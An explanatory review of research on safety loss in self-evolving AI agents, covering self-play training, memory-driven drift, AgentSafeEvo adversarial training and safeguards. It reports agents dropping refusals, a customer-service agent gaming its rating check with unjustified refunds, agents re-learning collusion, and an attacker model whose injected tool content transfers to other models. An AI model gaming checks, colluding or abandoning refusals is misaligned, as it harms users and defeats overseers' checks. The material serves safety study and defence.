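Every score fell. Chance could explain the 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, which has only 400 requests, but it is less likely to explain the drop on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. The largest change is in the last column, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

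Some of the decline in the first three columns may reflect greater competence. Before training, some of a base model's responses may count as safe only because they are useless. This can't explain the last column, which counts only clear refusals.

Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions from a run with the 7-billion-parameter coding model and found ordinary programming exercises, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions from that run. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the reinforcement learning loop. They suggest that the pressure to succeed at tasks, rather than bad data, is the main cause.

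The experiment shows that harmless data can reduce safety, but suggests the problem isn't specific to self-written tasks. To find out whether the loop adds to the harm, someone would need to train the same model with the same algorithm on harmless tasks written by people.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer. A tutor model writes its tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. On 140 risky cases, the share in which the agent completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. This measure also depends on ability. The agent's average success rate on ordinary tasks in five applications rose from 11% to 35%, so it could probably complete more harmful tasks even if it were no more willing to attempt them. But it seems to have become more willing too, because a separate measure of unsafe intentions rose in most categories, and the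 trained agent carried out some requests that the original had refused.

*Absolute Zero* reports a different warning sign. Llama3.1-8B trained with the paper's method occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". They print an example and call for training that takes safety into account. One example doesn't establish how often this happens or whether it would lead to harmful actions. Yu and colleagues argue that such patterns could grow over successive rounds, because self-play usually rewards the outcome and leaves the intermediate reasoning unsupervised.

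### Agents that change without training

An agent that keeps a record of past tasks can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, stores lessons from its work. Shao and colleagues ran it with a 480-billion-parameter model on ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when its prompt included lessons from those repairs.

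In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and customers' ratings. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60, it had started giving refunds to customers who shouldn't have received them. The agent was exploiting the check, since the rating measured how pleased the customer was, not whether the refund was justified.

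Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that GPT-4o carried out 37% of a set of harmful web requests without stored experience and 51% with experience from harmless tasks. As a control, they replaced that experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the figure was 38%. The increase therefore came from the content of the experience rather than the length of the prompt.

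Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, study how experience can undo a trained preference. In one experiment, agents chose between solving a mathematics problem with a coding tool and reasoning without it. Each attempt reduced the reward by 0.7 with the tool or 0.2 without it, and a correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

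Researchers first used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to favour the tool, then put records of easy problems in its prompt. After five such problems, its tool use on hard ones fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of a model without the preference training fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. Using a tool too rarely isn't dangerous in itself, but the experiment shows that a few rewarded shortcuts can quickly outweigh earlier training.

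In another experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. When four were enough, GRPO training had reduced collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%, but it rose again over three rounds as the agents saw it succeed. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often to nearly zero. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their assigned roles kept doing so over six rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but their results also show that experience can reinforce good behaviour when violations aren't rewarded.

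These studies differ in how closely they resemble a co-evolution loop.

| System or study | Source of the tasks | What changes | Trained task generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | The model itself | Weights | Yes |
| SEAgent | A tutor model that follows the agent's progress | Weights | Not described |
| SE-Agent | An existing software benchmark | Stored lessons | No |
| Memory experiments with GPT-4o | Existing web tasks | Stored experience | No |
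| *Alignment Tipping Process* | Problems and games from the researchers | History in the prompt | No |

Only *Absolute Zero* clearly trains its task generator, and its agent doesn't use tools. None of these studies tested *GenEnv*, *Tool-R0* or *Agent0*, so the evidence about tool-using agents trained jointly with a task generator is indirect.

### Using the loop to train safety

A developer can also include safety in the loop's reward. Zong and colleagues describe many earlier systems in which one model writes attacks and another learns to resist them, though most of these concern harmful text rather than actions. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole agent tasks. Its attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' responses, and its defender tries to complete the legitimate part of the task without doing harm. Both start as Qwen3-8B,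 and half of the starting scenarios are benign.

A 27-billion-parameter judge scores each of the defender's rollouts +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for usefulness, and the reward is the sum. Doing the legitimate work safely earns 2, as does safely refusing a request that is entirely harmful. Refusing the whole task when part of it was legitimate earns 0. The usefulness score matters because an agent can look safe by doing very little. *SafeEvolve* (2026), which trains an agent and its harness for safety, reports that ordinary GRPO improved some safety scores but sharply reduced the agent's ability to use tools.

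The attacker's reward for a task is the defender's average reward with the sign reversed. As with Hillis's parasites, the attacker gains by defeating its opponent, even when the opponent can learn nothing from the defeat. Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight that depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the defender's rewards:

```
weight = 1 + λ × (spread − average spread) / largest deviation
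```

The program computes the average and the largest deviation from it over all the tasks written from the same starting scenario. It multiplies both models' GRPO advantages by this weight. The table shows the calculation for three invented tasks with λ = 0.5.

| Task | Defender's rewards | Spread | Weight | Attacker's advantage | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.67 |
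| B | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| C | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.07 | −1.07 |

The defender learns nothing from task A, and the weight halves how strongly training pushes the attacker to write more tasks like it. The weight gives task B more influence over the defender, but it also pushes the attacker slightly harder away from tasks like B, because the attacker's advantage on B is negative. So the weighting mainly discourages hopeless tasks and doesn't always encourage informative ones.

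The next table compares the results with those for a fixed attacker, which kept writing new tasks while only the defender learned.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | *AgentSafeEvo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe outcomes | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo, user tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
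| BFCL, ordinary tool calls | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| ALFWorld, ordinary household tasks | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, most of the advantage over a fixed attacker comes from training the attacker. Joint training without the weights reduced unsafe outcomes to 22.9%, and adding the weights reduced them by another 5.1 points. ALFWorld accuracy was 36.70% without weights and 43.72% with shared weights. Weighting only the attacker's updates gave the best safety score, with 14.1% unsafe outcomes, but ALFWorld accuracy fell to 29.05%. A developer who looked only at safety scores would therefore have chosen a less capable agent.

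These results also bear on whether a trained generator beats a frozen one, and the safety gains are large. Each score averages three runs and has a reported spread. However, the untrained model's scores also have a spread, so the runs may be repeated tests of the same model rather than separate training runs. The comparison also doesn't control for computing time.

The defender is still far from secure. On 100 scenarios kept out of training, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the trained defender. Training also made the attacker more effective against models it hadn't trained against. Its success rate on Llama3.3-70B rose from 43.7% to 80.7%. Training a safer agent this way also produces a stronger attacker, which the developer has to keep secure. Wang and colleagues have withheld the program that created their attack data.

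### Safeguards for the training loop

Shao and colleagues recommend running agent-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict limits on files, memory and network access. They didn't test this. A sandbox can limit the damage an agent does during training, but it can't stop the agent from learning to accept harmful requests, which it might carry out after release.

Reading a sample of tasks can reveal harmful or broken ones, although rare faults require a large sample. If 1% of tasks are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. But the *Absolute Zero* tasks looked harmless, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the loss of refusals.

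Regular safety tests can reveal a decline in safety. Shao and colleagues tested two *Absolute Zero* runs every 10 steps for 200 steps and saw safety decline gradually. They used the tests to measure the decline, not to stop it. A developer should compare each round with the starting model, not just with the previous round. A rule that allows a loss of 2 points per round would let an agent lose 10 points over five rounds without raising an alarm. With only 400 test requests, a developer also can't learn much from small changes between rounds. The tests should include legitimate requests too, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

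If safety falls too far, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Shao and colleagues also recommend this but didn't test it in a training loop. Restoring the agent's weights would undo the fall in safety, along with any skills learned since that checkpoint. The generator, stored tasks and any memory may need restoring too. If the developer then resumes training with the same rewards, the agent may well lose its refusals again.

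Repairing the agent after training has had partial success. Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%. However, this model had lost the least of the four models on HarmBench, and they didn't try the repair on the coding models that had almost stopped refusing.

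Shao and colleagues instructed agents that learn through memory to treat past experience as reference material, not as rules. This raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the GPT-4o memory experiments, storing examples of refusals prevented much of the rise in harmful actions, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.
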